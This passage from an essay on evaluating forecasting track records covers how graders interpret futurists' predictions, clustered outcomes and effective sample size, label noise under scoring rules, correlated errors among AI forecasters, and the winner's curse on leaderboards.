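Most of the gap comes from how the graders interpreted the wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct, citing iPods worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting music players, cameras and phones as computers. He argues that we should not use today's marketing categories to define what "personal computer" meant in the 1990s. His argument is reasonable, but a reader in 1999 could hardly have known that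 a music player in a pocket would count as a computer embedded in clothing.

In written instructions published in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Armstrong tried to get graders to read each prediction as someone would have in 1999. A prediction counted only if someone who believed it then could have profited from it. Graders had to decide what words such as "many" and "routinely" would have meant at the time and give ambiguous predictions no benefit of the doubt. The instructions give the example of "Two mighty towers will fall", which in hindsight seems to refer to the September 11 attacks but could equally have meant that two institutions would decline.

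Deadlines were another point of disagreement. Kurzweil counted predictions as essentially correct if he expected them to come true within a year or two. He defends this by citing his $20,000 bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. He concedes that he will lose if one passes in 2033, but he thinks his vision of the future will still have been essentially correct, because his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen. This is Tetlock's "right but early" defense. It has some force in an argument about the general direction of technology, but much less for someone who planned a product launch around the date.

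Lateness cannot explain much of the gap in scores, however, because Armstrong's graders also allowed two extra years, counting anything that had come true by 2011, and still found only 42% of the statements true or weakly true. But Armstrong wrote the allowance down before grading began and applied it to every statement.

The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. The book predicted that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true. The success rate is 50% if the claims are counted separately, but 0% if they are treated as one prediction that must be right in every part.

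Kurzweil fairly objects to selective grading by some of his critics, one of whom listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out almost all of the 127 he considered correct or essentially correct. The volunteers avoided that kind of selection, but they may have made factual mistakes. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that graders might not know how widespread some new technologies already were, while Kurzweil might overestimate it. The gap between the two volunteer groups also shows how much depends on the graders. The Youtopia volunteers, who had nearly the same instructions but could choose which statements to grade, found 12 percentage points fewer true. Both groups were still far below Kurzweil's own 86%, so his figure is not a good estimate of how an outsider would have read the book.

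### How much graders agree

Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book. This time 34 people gave 3,078 grades to 105 statements, and 24 of the graders judged every statement. About 24% of the grades were true or weakly true, and just over half were plain false.

With so many grades per statement, Armstrong could measure how well the graders agreed. He numbered the scale from 1 for true to 5 for false and calculated the standard deviation of the grades for each statement. This is 0 if everyone gives the same grade, about 1.4 if the grades are spread evenly over the five points, and 2 if half say true and half say false. The average was 0.97, which is moderate agreement. The graders agreed completely on only five statements, all of which they rated false. One of these was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected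 into the eyes.

The graders disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the prediction that computation would be "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue". They were living in the period the prediction covered and could look up the facts, so they probably disagreed about what the words meant. Averaging their grades would put the statement near the middle of the scale, as if it were half true, so reporting that it had no agreed meaning is more informative.

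### Strict and lenient scores for other futurists

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites two opposite verdicts on the record of futurists. The programmer Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists and graded their predictions as written. Luu rated as correct 4 of 59 predictions by Ray Kurzweil (7%), 3% of those by the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% of those by the consultant Patrick Dixon. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reached a milder verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

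Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and sorted the predictions into correct, incorrect, and ambiguous or near miss. Karnofsky left the last group out when he calculated success rates. The same counts, for predictions looking at least 30 years ahead, can also give a strict score that treats ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong, or a lenient one that treats them as right:

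| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Strict | Karnofsky's method | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 28% | 32% | 39% |

Heinlein comes last under all three rules. Clarke is ahead of Asimov under the strict rule and behind him under the lenient one, so these grades don't show which of the two was the better forecaster.

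How ambiguous cases were treated explains only part of the difference between Luu and Karnofsky, since all three writers stay above 25% even under the strict rule. The two projects also graded different people and used different standards for "correct". Luu left out predictions too vague to be false and objected that Arb had marked some of these correct, including a remark that computers "may well" come to foster human creativity. Arb also graded undated predictions, assigning them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones.

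Luu's grades show how much the grading rule can matter. The software engineer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004. Luu graded them as written and gave them 4.5 out of 9, but estimated that they would score between 7 and 8 if Yegge got credit for being right about the general direction, as futurists often do. The looser rule would raise Yegge's success rate from 50% to between 78% and 89%.

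Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, although both used the same volunteers' grades. Karnofsky compared the total numbers of true and false grades. Luu objected to pooling the grades and averaged them for each statement instead. Only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) then rounded to "true", compared with 12% of the individual grades. Averaging pulls scores towards the middle from both ends, so the share of "false" also fell, from just over half of the individual grades to 32 statements (30%). Luu's 3% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of predictions that came true, and is closer to the share that almost every grader considered true.

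Karnofsky's conclusion depends on difficulty as well as success rates. He thought Asimov's record of getting about half his predictions right was impressive because they were detailed and not obvious, and he called Heinlein's record bad. Arb's summary, in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, was that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Arb had rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and Heinlein got only 1 of 17 difficult predictions right, not counting an ambiguous one. But the raters knew what had happened, so hindsight bias could have affected the difficulty ratings too. Asking people at the time what they expected would have given better evidence, but nobody did that for these predictions.

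### Would AI write 90% of the code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) files the 90% forecast under 2025 and grades it "Missed". But Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Both could be right about the facts, because the forecast left three things open.

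"The code" could mean all new software in the world, the code of leading technology companies, or Anthropic's own. In April 2025, the chief executive of Google, one of the largest AI developers, put the AI-written share of its new code at well over 30%. Reaching 90% across the whole industry within five months would have been an enormous jump, but it was much more plausible at a company like Anthropic, which builds coding tools that its staff use all day.

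AI's share of the code written depends on which lines are counted. Suppose that in one week an AI system generates 1,800 lines of code and a programmer writes 200. The programmer throws away 1,200 of the AI's lines, which were failed attempts and single-use scripts, and ships the rest along with all 200 of their own. The AI wrote 90% of the lines produced but 75% of the lines shipped. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a related problem with questions about the share of labor that AI automates. New technology often adds a different kind of work instead of replacing the old kind. If AI writes thousands of small programs that nobody would have paid a person to write, its share of all code rises even if programmers write as much as before.

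Amodei's forecast of three to six months from March 2025 gave a deadline between June and September. A grader who allows until the end of the year, as the Ledger's filing suggests, gives him about three extra months. He himself claimed success a month after the later date.

"Missed" is the better grade, because someone who heard the forecast in March 2025 would probably have taken "the code" to mean code in general. The forecast was still informative, though, and a reader who cares about the most advanced AI companies may reasonably want to see the narrower reading as well. A scorable version might have been that AI would generate at least 90% of the lines added to the main code of five named companies in the 30 days before September 10, 2025, according to the companies' own published figures. It would also have needed a probability, because "I think" could mean 55% or 95%, and a miss worsens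 a forecaster's score far more at 95%.

Many of the things people forecast about AI are harder to define than code. One forecaster quoted in *Hurdles* knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", so two people can give very different dates for it while expecting the same events. Experts can also give different answers to the same survey question when it is worded in two ways.

### Disputed and mistaken resolutions

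Written rules do not prevent every dispute. In 2025 Polymarket traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. The market's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and after repeated disputes a vote of token holders settled the question as No. Forecasters therefore had to predict the vote as well as the outfit. The question would have failed Metaculus's Clairvoyance Test, because someone who had seen every photograph of the summit in advance still could not have given the answer.

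Automated grading also introduces errors. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved. Even a few wrong labels can change which of two confident forecasters looks better.

Suppose an event has probability b and a share e of all labels, chosen at random, are wrong. The record will then say Yes with probability

q = b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e.

A proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for stating the probability of what the record will say, which is now q instead of b. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster can then get a better log score by keeping every probability away from 0% and 100% than by stating the true one. Take events that really do happen 99.9% of the time. One forecaster honestly says 99.9%, and another never goes above 97%. Their expected log scores, where higher is better, are:

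| Share of wrong labels | Honest forecast of 99.9% | Cautious forecast of 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.008 | −0.034 |
| 1% | −0.077 | −0.069 |
| 5% | −0.353 | −0.207 |

The honest forecaster, who says 99.9%, beats the cautious one, who says 97%, when all labels are correct, but loses when 1% are wrong. Under the log score, the penalty for each wrong label is 6.9 points for the 99.9% forecast and 3.5 for the 97% forecast. The Brier score limits the damage because its penalty is never more than 1 per question. Still, with 5% of labels wrong, someone who always knew the truth and always said 0% or 100% would have an average Brier score of 0.05 instead of 0. The same errors hardly affect the ranking on questions where forecasts stay between 30% and 70%.

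Rechecking only the questions on which a confident forecaster appears to have been wrong biases the record, because it corrects the grading mistakes that hurt the forecaster and leaves those that helped. The grader should also recheck a random sample of questions, including apparent successes, and report how many labels changed.

### A procedure for grading

The criteria should name the source that will decide the question, the deadline with its time zone, the unit of measurement and the threshold. An easy way to test them is to invent several outcomes, including awkward ones, and have two people grade each outcome from the criteria alone. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. The criteria in the five-company version of Amodei's forecast would fail if one of the companies published no figures, a problem this test would probably have caught.

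Criteria written after the event are better than none, but they can test a different claim from the one forecast. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In an entry from June 2026, AI Forecast Ledger grades this by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and cites a 17% rise in their number between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair test of his advice to stop training radiologists, but not of his literal forecast that AI would read scans better than they do.

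The rules also need a fallback for cases the criteria do not settle. The organizer can name a referee in advance or annul the question, but must choose between them before anyone knows which forecasters would benefit. Annulment is the safer way to keep individual grades fair, as long as the record lists the annulled questions.

Graders should not know whose forecast they are reading. For old predictions, an organizer can remove names and mix statements from several people, although a famous claim will still be recognizable. This is impossible when forecasters grade themselves, as the AI 2027 team did with its scenario, so outsiders need to repeat the grading.

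At least two people should grade every forecast without seeing each other's answers, and the record should include how often they agreed. Raw agreement can be misleading when most forecasts fail. If two graders each mark 80% of forecasts wrong, they will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these graders agree on 80% of forecasts, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. AI Forecast Ledger uses two language models as blind graders and reports whether they agree. This is cheap, but the models may have learned from much the same text and share the same mistakes, so people should check at least a sample of their grades.

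Finally, organizers should write down rules for a strict and a lenient reading before grading starts, and the record should give results under both. If a forecaster beats a rival under both, the choice of reading does not affect who ranks higher. If the order changes, as it does for Asimov and Clarke, the grades do not show who was better. All this takes work, and organizers should plan for people to drop out. Of the 18 volunteers who offered to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, only nine did.

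## Counting independent outcomes instead of questions

A record with a complete question pool and careful grading can still depend on very few events. In 2024, someone who forecast the presidential race in every US state could have been right about all the close ones because of one national shift towards the Republicans. A reader can check for this by asking how many separate things had to go right for the record to look this good.

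### How correlation changes a score

Questions whose outcomes depend on a shared cause, such as one election, form a cluster. Clustering widens the spread of possible scores, because a forecaster does well or badly on the whole cluster depending on whether they are right about the shared cause. Very good and very bad records both become more common, which is why some contestants deliberately bet on a shared cause. Clustering does not raise a forecaster's expected score, since the expected average over 100 questions is the average of the 100 expected scores, whether or not the outcomes move together. Track records become inflated when someone reports only the lucky period or the lucky forecaster.

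The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose two forecasters answer the same n questions, and take the difference between their scores on each one. These differences have a standard deviation of σ. The questions come in clusters of k, two differences from the same cluster have correlation r, and differences from separate clusters are uncorrelated. The sum of the differences in one cluster contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so its variance is

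kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = kσ²[1 + (k − 1)r].

Adding up the n/k clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average difference:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (k − 1)r].

If the questions were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor 1 + (k − 1)r is called the design effect in survey sampling. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

In this example, a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.05 better than a rival's on 100 questions, grouped in five clusters of 20, with r = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. The standard error below is the typical distance between the measured average difference and the true one.

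| | 100 independent questions | 5 clusters of 20, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 | 10.5 |
| Effective sample size | 100 | 9.5 |
| Standard error | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Edge of 0.05, in standard errors | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of so large an edge with no real difference | 0.6% | 22% |

An edge that looks convincing on 100 independent questions could therefore easily be luck on the clustered ones. Writing more questions about the same five causes would hardly help. With 1,000 questions in each cluster, the effective sample size would still be just under 10. Adding a sixth cluster of 20 questions to the original five would raise it from 9.5 to 11.4.

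Uneven clusters reduce the effective sample size more than even ones. If one election supplies 80 of the 100 questions, with outcomes correlated at r = 0.5, and the other 20 are unrelated, the effective sample size is about 3.

The r in the formula is the correlation between score differences, which can be very different from the correlation between outcomes. If one forecaster says p, the rival says q, and the outcome is y (1 or 0), the difference between their Brier scores is

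(q − y)² − (p − y)² = q² − p² + 2(p − q)y.

Only the last term depends on the outcome. If p is higher than q on both of two questions, the score differences have the same correlation as the outcomes. If p is higher on one and lower on the other, the correlation has the same size but the opposite sign.

Suppose the outcomes in 20 equally close states have a correlation of 0.5. If one forecaster gives the Democrat five points more than a rival in every state, the comparison between them depends mostly on the national result. The design effect is 10.5, so the 20 states are worth about two independent questions. If the forecaster is instead five points higher in ten states and five points lower in the other ten, the gains and losses from a national swing roughly cancel. The design effect is then 0.5, so the 20 states are worth 40 independent questions. The effective sample size therefore depends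 on where the two forecasters disagree and can't be calculated from the questions alone.

### Putting the correction into practice

The organizer should group questions by shared cause before seeing any scores, because someone who has seen the scores may try several groupings and keep the one with the smallest standard error. A set of AI milestones, for example, may all depend on one trend in computing power. Some questions fit in two groups, such as a question about US tariffs in 2025, which depends on both trade negotiations and the 2024 election. If it is unclear whether two groups are separate, merging them is usually safer. Merging them wrongly mainly makes the estimate less precise, while splitting a real cluster makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

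The next step is to subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on each question, which removes any difficulty that affected both equally. If the clusters are equal in size, the clustered standard error can be calculated from each cluster's average difference alone. Suppose the five averages are +0.26, +0.14, +0.02, −0.03 and −0.14. Their mean is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.155, so the standard error is 0.155 ÷ √5 = 0.069. This method doesn't require an estimate of r, because any correlation within a cluster already affects how much the cluster averages vary.

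Another way to estimate the standard error is to resample whole clusters. A computer draws five clusters at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results is the estimate. Drawing individual questions instead would break up the clusters and again give the misleadingly small error of 0.02.

Both methods become unreliable with few clusters. With five clusters, a 95% confidence interval should extend 2.8 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2, so in this example it runs from about −0.14 to +0.24. Resampling also underestimates the standard error, by about 11% with five clusters and 29% with two.

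Resampling can only reuse clusters that the record already contains. If two forecasters are equally good, the first will still beat the second in three elections out of three one time in eight, and in five out of five about 3% of the time. Every resample of either record would also show the first forecaster ahead, which makes the first look certain to be better.

A large shock can also affect several clusters that seemed independent. In 2019, questions about air travel, oil prices, unemployment, elections and sport would have looked like five separate clusters, but COVID-19 affected all of them in 2020. Even a weak correlation between clusters matters, because it applies to so many pairs of questions. A correlation of only 0.05 between score differences in separate clusters raises the design effect in the example from 10.5 to 14.5 and reduces the effective sample size to 6.9. The clustered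 standard error would not reflect this correlation, because a shock that improves all five cluster averages by 0.05 raises the overall edge by 0.05 but leaves the spread between clusters unchanged.

The remedy is to repeat the comparison over separate periods, as Paleka and colleagues recommend for tests of language models. They add that the forecast dates must vary as well as the outcome dates. If a forecaster made every prediction in September 2024, questions about early 2025 and late 2025 both depend on who won the US presidential election that November. Separate periods take years to accumulate in a live test, so it may not be possible to estimate a young record's uncertainty well. In that case, reporting the number of clusters and the result in each is better than giving a precise-looking interval.

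### How many elections it takes to tell forecasters apart

US presidential elections produce hundreds of state forecasts but only one national result every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long a forecaster would need to build a convincing record. They counted the elections needed for a forecaster of fixed accuracy to have a 95% chance of having called more winners correctly than a pundit who flips a coin.

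| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly, which would put it in the 75% row. The calculation is generous in assuming that elections are independent and that skill never changes, but the 95% requirement is strict. After four elections, a 75% forecaster has a 66% chance of being ahead of the coin-flipper and a 13% chance of being behind, so even a short record gives some evidence of skill, though it is weak.

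A bigger objection is that counting winners ignores most of the forecast. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who has worked on The Economist's election model, raised this objection in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), his reply to the paper. He points out that forecasters also predict the vote margin, and that it would have been ridiculous to treat a landslide such as 1984 as a coin flip. Someone who predicted that landslide to within two points showed more skill than someone who only named the winner.

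Scoring the margin can greatly shorten the wait, but only against a poor rival. Suppose a forecaster's errors on the vote share have a standard deviation of 2 points and a naive rival's errors have a standard deviation of 6, with all errors independent and normally distributed. After four elections, the forecaster has a 95% chance of having the smaller mean squared error. If the rival's standard deviation is 3 points, reaching the same 95% chance takes 18 elections, or 72 years. Recent elections have been close, so a rival who always predicts a tie no longer makes very large errors.

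Gelman and Grimmer's team agree that election results cannot rank the serious forecasters. Grimmer's team imagined a forecaster who correctly gives events an 89% chance and a competitor who gives the same events 85%. It would take 2,588 years for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of having the better record. But the expected gap between their Brier scores is only (0.89 − 0.85)² = 0.0016, so a user who picked the wrong one would lose very little. Results can expose much worse forecasts more quickly, such as Gelman's example of models that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016.

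FiveThirtyEight argues that its sample is larger because its forecasts cover individual states as well as the whole country. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight, whose comments Gelman published, noted that a random guesser doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. Getting one such state wrong would wipe out any gain from guessing 50% in the close ones. But a random guesser is easy to beat, and Morris himself suggested comparing the forecasts with a pundit who is harder to beat, one who expects each state to vote as it did last time, and grading on vote share instead of wins.

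Grimmer and colleagues answer that state results are too closely correlated to add much information. Their formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy is equivalent to the design effect. With 51 contests and a correlation of 0.3 between correct calls, one election is worth about three independent results, and four elections are worth about 13 instead of 204. Splitting the states into counties would add even less, because a polling error in one county is likely to appear in the next.

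They also ran a more realistic simulation. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, drew thousands of years of election maps from it, and counted how many elections it took for the true model to be reliably ahead of each competitor. The competitors included the prediction market PredictIt and FiveThirtyEight's own outdated forecast from 2016.

| Competitor | State Brier score | State accuracy | Squared error on electoral votes |
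|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 27 | 29 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 529 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | 302 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 23 | 33 |

State probabilities therefore help more than the paper's summary suggests. For The Economist's forecast, they reduce the number of elections needed from 302 to 21. But 21 elections take 84 years, and the simulation assumes that voters and models stay the same throughout. Doing better on average across states also does not guarantee a better national forecast, because that depends mostly on a few large, close states.

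Congressional races are more useful than extra states because they add midterm elections, which are new clusters. But each election year still has only one national swing. In 2010, Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, gave Republicans a 60% to 90% chance in 39 House races, and they won 38. His probabilities implied about 30 wins. If the races were independent, the gap would be about three standard deviations, which would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too cautious. If the surprises in different races had a correlation of 0.2, the gap would be only about one standard deviation, and a somewhat larger national swing than expected could explain nearly all of it. The correlation between outcomes is the right one to use here because this is a test of calibration, not a comparison of two forecasters.

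Some forecasters now account for correlated outcomes in their models. FiftyPlusOne, a site that forecasts the 2026 House and Senate elections, describes a method that draws on research about correlated polling errors. Simulated elections from this kind of model imply how often many races should miss in the same direction, so a grader can compare the actual number of misses with the simulations instead of guessing at a correlation.

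Betting profits, like other scores, can depend on only a few independent outcomes. The economist Rajiv Sethi and co-authors tested election models by giving each one a virtual trader, who bet against market prices whenever the model disagreed with them. This test takes into account the size of each disagreement and compares the models with a strong reference forecast, the market price. But all the races were from 2020 and 2022, so the test covers only two national elections, however many trades it includes.

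In 2019 FiveThirtyEight evaluated all its forecasts in politics and sports, according to FlowingData's *FiveThirtyEight evaluates their forecasts* (2019). Sports provide many more separate events than elections, and good calibration there is evidence that the staff understand probability. It is much weaker evidence that their presidential model handles polls well, and Grimmer's team doubt that skill in forecasting sports, or even congressional races, carries over to presidential ones.

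The same team found no clear winner between forecasts based on polls and those based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth. Poll-based forecasts came closer to the vote share in 2008 and 2012, so they would have looked better after two elections, but fundamentals came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points. The comparison is uneven because each year's fundamentals figure averages at least ten forecasts, whose errors can cancel, while the poll-based figure comes from individual models.

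### What agreement among AI systems is worth

The same formula applies when several forecasters answer one question. If m equally accurate, unbiased forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r] forecasters with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasters is less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

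*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the COVID-19 models that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined into one forecast. The combined forecast had 66% of the error of a simple reference forecast, only slightly better than the best single model's 67%. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, that figure could have been about 3%. But the models fell into a few families whose members often had error correlations above 0.95.

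AI systems from different companies can also make strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models function as a single forecaster with some noise. By the formula above, they are worth about 1.2 independent models.

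Leaked answers may have affected this result, because the questions resolved between January 2019 and December 2025. GPT-4o's stated training cutoff is October 2023, and at least 199 of the questions had resolved before November 2022. Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were both extremely confident and correct, and the correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. But this filter keeps questions whose answers leaked to only one or two models, and it removes some that were just easy. On the remaining questions, the models' Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.25, close to the score for always forecasting 50%. Leakage can raise or lower the correlation, depending on whether the same answers leaked to each model, so the study can't show how closely the models' errors would match on future events.

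A more basic problem with the 0.77 is that the models' errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If events happen half the time and two forecasters pick unrelated numbers around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both sets of errors, while each forecaster's own choices contribute only 0.04. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25 ÷ 0.29 = 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 does mean that averaging the models removes little of their squared error, but it is not evidence that they share the same blind spots. A better test would measure whether the models' departures from a good crowd forecast match. Spiro could have run this test, since the Metaculus community's forecast was available for every question.

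Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, guarded against leakage more convincingly. Fifteen language models without internet access forecast 94 questions from the play-money market Manifold, all of which resolved after the latest stated cutoff of any model. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Averaging the models therefore did not produce good forecasts, at least when they had no recent news.

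The leading models had looked much stronger on earlier questions. On a set that included many events from before the cutoffs, the average of five small models scored 36% worse than the average of the ten models from major AI companies. On the 94 later questions, it scored only 9% worse, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth.

Douven also trained a formula on 160 older questions to give each model its own weight. It scored 0.241 on the new questions, much better than the plain average but only slightly better than forecasting 50% every time. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while individual accuracy had almost no relation to weight. With only 15 models, these results are suggestive at best. Nine models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Negative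 weights are a sensible way to correct for a consistent bias, but they could fail badly if the next version of a model had a different bias.

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts, so averaging reduces error more when the forecasts differ more. If two models forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If they forecast 69% and 71%, averaging lowers the score by only 0.0001. A model that disagrees with the others doesn't necessarily improve the average, though, because it may disagree by being wrong more often.

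In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts drawn from five models. They used 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and gave the models search results. The best team had two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 point, because each could replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from the rest.

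Aitchison and colleagues measured how much the forecasts themselves differed, so shared outcomes did not inflate the measured similarity as they did in Spiro's study. But they work for a forecasting company, used the same questions to choose the best of 101 teams and to score it, and reported no confidence intervals. With 113 questions from one spring, a difference of 1.7 points could easily be luck.

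Agreement was most extreme in a live stock market test. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily Buy or Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they unanimously chose Buy at least 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, while the majority of three independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

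Models that always say Buy are automatically right or wrong together, so the 0.96 mostly reflects how often they agreed. The agreement still matters to an investor who takes three Buys as three separate reasons to buy. The models made more than 2,500 calls, mostly on technology companies, whose stocks tend to rise and fall together. Zhang judged each call by the stock's price about a month later, and the sample contains only about ten separate 20-day periods.

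Models can also agree because their forecasts are based on the same articles. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that tests with several AI agents report how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. It cites work in which giving each agent different evidence prevented herding. Without information about model differences and shared evidence, three AI systems that all forecast 80% should count as little more than one. Their agreement should make a reader more confident only if the systems' past departures from the crowd forecast were accurate and mostly unrelated to each other.

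## Correcting for having picked the best record

A record with a fixed question pool, careful grading and many independent outcomes can still mislead, because people usually look at records that were picked for their success, such as the top of a leaderboard, the system a company decided to announce, or the trader who got rich. The fourth check is to find out how many other records could have been picked instead.

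### How luck grows with the number of records

Suppose 100 forecasters are equally skilled and each one's average Brier score has a standard error of 0.02. The best of them will typically look about 0.05 better than the average forecaster, purely by luck. This is the winner's curse. Its expected size is the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution:

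| Equally skilled forecasters | Best one's lead, in standard errors | Best one's lead in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 527 (the number of entries tested on ForecastBench) | 3.1 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.08 |

An edge of 0.05 between two forecasters over 100 independent questions had only a 0.6% chance of arising by luck, but luck alone gives the best of 100 forecasters a lead that large on average.

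The lead grows slowly with the number of forecasters but in direct proportion to the standard error. In the five-cluster example, where the standard error is 0.065, the best of ten forecasters would look 0.10 better than average. The winner's score can therefore overstate their skill more in a small contest on correlated questions than in a huge contest on independent ones.

The count of records has to include unpublished ones. If a company tries 40 versions of an AI forecaster on the same questions and announces the best, luck adds about 0.04 to its lead over the average version. Luck adds less when the versions are similar, because they tend to be lucky on the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected lead from luck is half as large.

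### Why gamblers finish first

Choosing the top record also favors forecasters who take risks. Suppose a contest has 20 questions that will all resolve Yes if one party wins an evenly matched election and No if it loses. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25 either way. A gambler who says 95% throughout scores 0.0025 if the party wins and 0.9025 if it loses. The gambler averages 0.4525, which is much worse, but still comes first half the time, however many honest rivals there are. If somebody else gambles on the other party, one of the two gamblers always comes first.

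Against honest rivals who say 50%, even a small gamble wins first place half the time. Someone who says 55% scores either 0.2025 or 0.3025, and the expected score is only 0.0025 worse than the honest one. But a rival who says 60% will then win whenever both are right, so contestants who care only about first place have a reason to keep making more extreme forecasts than each other.

Paleka and colleagues describe a noisier version. A hidden coin toss decides whether each coin in a long series has a two-thirds or one-third chance of landing heads. Two forecasters each assume a different one of these biases. The one who is right gets an average log score of −0.64 and the other gets −0.87, while an honest forecaster who says 50% gets −0.69 either way. The honest forecaster has the best expected score but almost never beats both of the others.

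This can distort a leaderboard even if nobody gambles on purpose. If many language models with different political leanings forecast the same year's events, one may rank first because its leaning matched the election result. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current models make such consistent bets, because a model's forecasts often contradict each other.

Forecasters sometimes gamble on purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander asked 508 people to give probabilities for 71 questions about 2022, and Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) includes the winner's explanation. Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, tried to maximize his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer, because "last place was no worse than second". He looked for outcomes that few other entrants would predict, and he thought people were underrating the chance that Russia would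 invade Ukraine. An invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices, so he gave more extreme forecasts on those questions too. He thought that without an invasion he would have done much worse than the average entrant.

The eighth-place contestant said in his entry that he was being overconfident for the same reason, although contestants had been told on the form that honest answers were the best strategy. Kupyn's judgment about Ukraine was good, but his score also reflects how much he staked on it.

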